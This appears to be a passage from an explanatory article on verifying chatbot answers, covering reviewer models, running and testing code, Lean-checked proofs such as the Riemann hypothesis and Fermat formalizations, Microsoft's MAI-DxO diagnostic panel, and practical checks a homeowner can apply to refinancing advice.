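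The gain also shrinks if the reviewer tends to make the same mistakes as the writer. If the reviewer in the example caught only 40% of the wrong answers, 60 would get through, and 6.9% of the approved answers would be wrong. Yu and colleagues warn that the two models can share mistakes when they come from the same family or had similar training. Debates between several models have the same weakness if the models all rely on the same faulty source.

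Giving the reviewing model better evidence may matter more than choosing a different model for the review. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's o3 to mark medical diagnoses, including some from a system built on o3. The marking model had the full case file and the correct diagnosis. Physicians independently marked 112 of the same diagnoses and disagreed with the model on five, four of which they thought it had marked too strictly. A second chatbot reviewing the refinancing advice would not have comparable evidence unless the homeowner supplied the lender's quote.

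### Running the calculation

For arithmetic, a chatbot can write a short program and have a computer run it. This takes seconds, and the computer will calculate 4,800 ÷ 160 correctly. It will also report an error if the program calls a function that doesn't exist, so running the program can catch some invented facts about software.

The program may still do the wrong calculation. If it divides the fee by the old monthly payment instead of the monthly saving, it will run without an error and give a useless number. It also cannot detect an out-of-date fee.

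Programmers look for such mistakes with tests, which run a program on inputs with known answers. Suppose a chatbot writes a program to calculate how many whole months of savings are needed to cover a fee. With savings of $160 a month, it passes two tests, returning 30 months for a $4,800 fee and 20 months for a $3,200 fee. But the program always rounds down, so it also returns 30 months for a $4,900 fee, when the homeowner would still be $100 short. The right answer is 31. Neither test revealed the mistake because both fees are exact multiples of $160.

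Passing tests is therefore only partial evidence that a program is correct. Yu and colleagues cite *EvalPlus*, a stricter set of programming tests that rejected programs accepted by weaker tests and changed the ranking of some models. More tests help, but they can't cover every input or reveal a requirement that nobody thought to test.

A proof can sometimes show that code is correct for every possible input. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a widely used file-compression program, in a language called Lean. The new version passed zlib's tests, and the AI then wrote such a proof for it.

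### Seventeen million lines, all checked

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant, so a computer can check each step of a proof written in it. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), it dates from 2013 and reduces the need for mathematicians to recheck their work by hand. A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from earlier steps by fixed rules, regardless of whether a person or an AI wrote it or how convincing it sounds.

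On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function that encodes the prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) notes that the release consisted of a four-page note and the Lean code, without a conventional paper.

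The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.) They had checked four things:

1. Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis is the right one. Experts had already vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people reported that it did.
3. The code proves that exact statement. Two independent tools compared them.
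4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted it.

Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory is sound. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran separate checks on all 175,187 files. He also searched them for unproved assumptions and found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

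The kernel rejects every invalid step, so Claude could make any number of mistakes while writing the proof without leaving one in the finished version. In the earlier formula for correction, the share of invalid steps caught is effectively 100%. Without checking, the formula pⁿ would apply, and the length of the proof would matter much more. One of Rubinstein's checkers examined 1,484,729 definitions and results. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong and nobody checked them, the chance that all were right would be only 23%. With checking, the remaining risks are that the checkers are faulty or that the statement is wrong, and neither grows much with the length of the proof. Rubinstein also confirmed a version of about 76,000 lines that appeared on November 25. It is no more correct than the longer proof, but it is easier to study because it is over 200 times shorter.

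In a similar case, dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in eleven days to produce a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. They proved 30,300 intermediate theorems and used 29,500 of them. The unused ones did no harm. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate effort to formalize the theorem, compiled the code himself.

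Lean doesn't check whether the statement being proved is the one people care about. Yu and colleagues describe software that translates ordinary mathematics into formal language and may silently repair a flawed statement, so that the proof is valid but proves a different statement. The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore compared the statements separately.

Formal proof can't settle most consumer questions because the answers depend on facts about the world. Lean could prove that a homeowner who pays $4,800 in fees and saves $160 a month for 24 months loses $960, but a calculator could also show that. Lean couldn't prove that the lender charges $4,800 or that the homeowner will move.

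### A panel of simulated doctors

Medical diagnosis can't be checked in Lean either. Microsoft's Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) instead organizes the steps and has the model challenge its own conclusions along the way. Nori and colleagues described the system in 2025, and *Science* published a newer study of it in October 2026.

One model plays five roles. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates it after each finding. The second picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between them. The third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth looks for cheaper tests that would be just as informative, and the fifth checks for consistency. After the five roles debate, the panel asks the patient a question, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis.

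The *Science* study tested MAI-DxO on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Its diagnoses were correct about 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians, according to 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026). The physicians were generalists who could use textbooks and the internet, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, accuracy was 80% for MAI-DxO and 47% for physicians, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

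One patient had leg weakness, frequent falls, easy bruising, bleeding gums and teeth that had fallen out. GPT-5 on its own focused on nerve problems and gave a vague explanation involving several factors. MAI-DxO linked the bleeding gums to the patient's earlier stomach surgery and the lack of fruit in their diet, tested for vitamin C, and correctly diagnosed scurvy.

The panel should not get credit for the whole gap between 83% and 36%. The 2025 preprint tested its parts separately on the same set of cases, using o3 throughout. The physicians in that study tried only the 56 newest cases.

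| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| One panel | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| One panel with a spending limit | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Several panels, with another choosing the final answer | 85.5% | $7,184 |
| Physicians without reference materials | 19.9% | $2,963 |

Most of the advantage over physicians came from o3 itself. A single panel improved o3's accuracy by only 3.3 points, which could be due to chance, but it cut the cost of tests and visits by 40%. Running several panels raised accuracy by another 3.6 points, so repeated attempts seem to have helped. Weaker models gained more, and the average gain across models was 11 points.

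Some of the savings came from asking questions before ordering tests. One patient in the preprint had drunk hand sanitizer in the hospital. Working by itself, o3 identified an antibiotic as a possible cause, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitizer first and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy's *AI vs doctors* (2025) criticized the preprint for barring physicians from using textbooks or consulting colleagues. The *Science* study allowed reference materials, which addressed part of that objection, and the physicians still did much worse than the AI. But the study used simulations instead of real consultations, as International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) stresses.

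In the preprint's simulation, another language model had the case file and answered questions in clear clinical language. It also made up plausible results for tests that the original doctors hadn't ordered. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies and flagged eight, so it seems to have done both well. Real patients are less helpful, and in the Oxford trial many left out important symptoms.

The hard cases also included no healthy patients, so Nori and colleagues couldn't measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in a healthy person. A system that readily suggests rare diseases would do well on these cases but might order unnecessary tests for many healthy people. Microsoft's next study, with a Boston hospital, will test whether the system can help prioritize patients in emergency waiting rooms.

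### What a user can do

OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* advises users to open links, verify quotes and data, and use the code tool for accurate calculations. It also warns that ChatGPT can be confident when it is wrong. Training a model to state its confidence more accurately may eventually help people decide what to check, but for now it is better for them to start with the claims that would change their decision if wrong.

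**More reasoning can help with calculations.** Reasoning nearly eliminated GPT-5.5's errors on *HalluWorld*'s chess questions but didn't help with its questions about described rooms. A higher setting is therefore worth the wait when comparing six loans, but it won't fill in a missing fee that someone still has to look up. It's also sensible to ask the chatbot to do the calculations in code.

**One check is to open the cited source and find the claim on the page.** A working link is weak evidence for a claim, since more than half of the pages GPT-5.4 linked to in Onweller and colleagues' test didn't support its claims. The homeowner should search the page for the fee, then check its date and any conditions. If the fee isn't there, the lender's written quote is a better source than another chatbot answer.

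One useful check is to **recompute one key number**, ideally one that could reverse the advice. For the homeowner, that number is the $3,840 limit on the fees, which takes one multiplication to check (160 × 24). The limit also shows how precisely the homeowner needs to know the fee. A fee of $4,500 or $4,800 leads to the same decision, but a fee of $3,200 would reverse it.

**Asking again in a new chat** removes earlier mistakes and the brother-in-law's opinion from the conversation, as long as the new question includes the facts and leaves out the first answer and any hint of what the user hopes to hear. If the product has a memory feature, notes from the old chat may carry over unless the user turns it off first. Reversing the question can also help, for instance by asking whether keeping the old loan would be better. Arcuschin and colleagues found contradictions that way.

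If the two chats disagree, at least one is wrong, and comparing their fees, dates and assumptions will often show why. If they agree, the homeowner should still check the lender's quote, because both chats may have used the same wrong fee.
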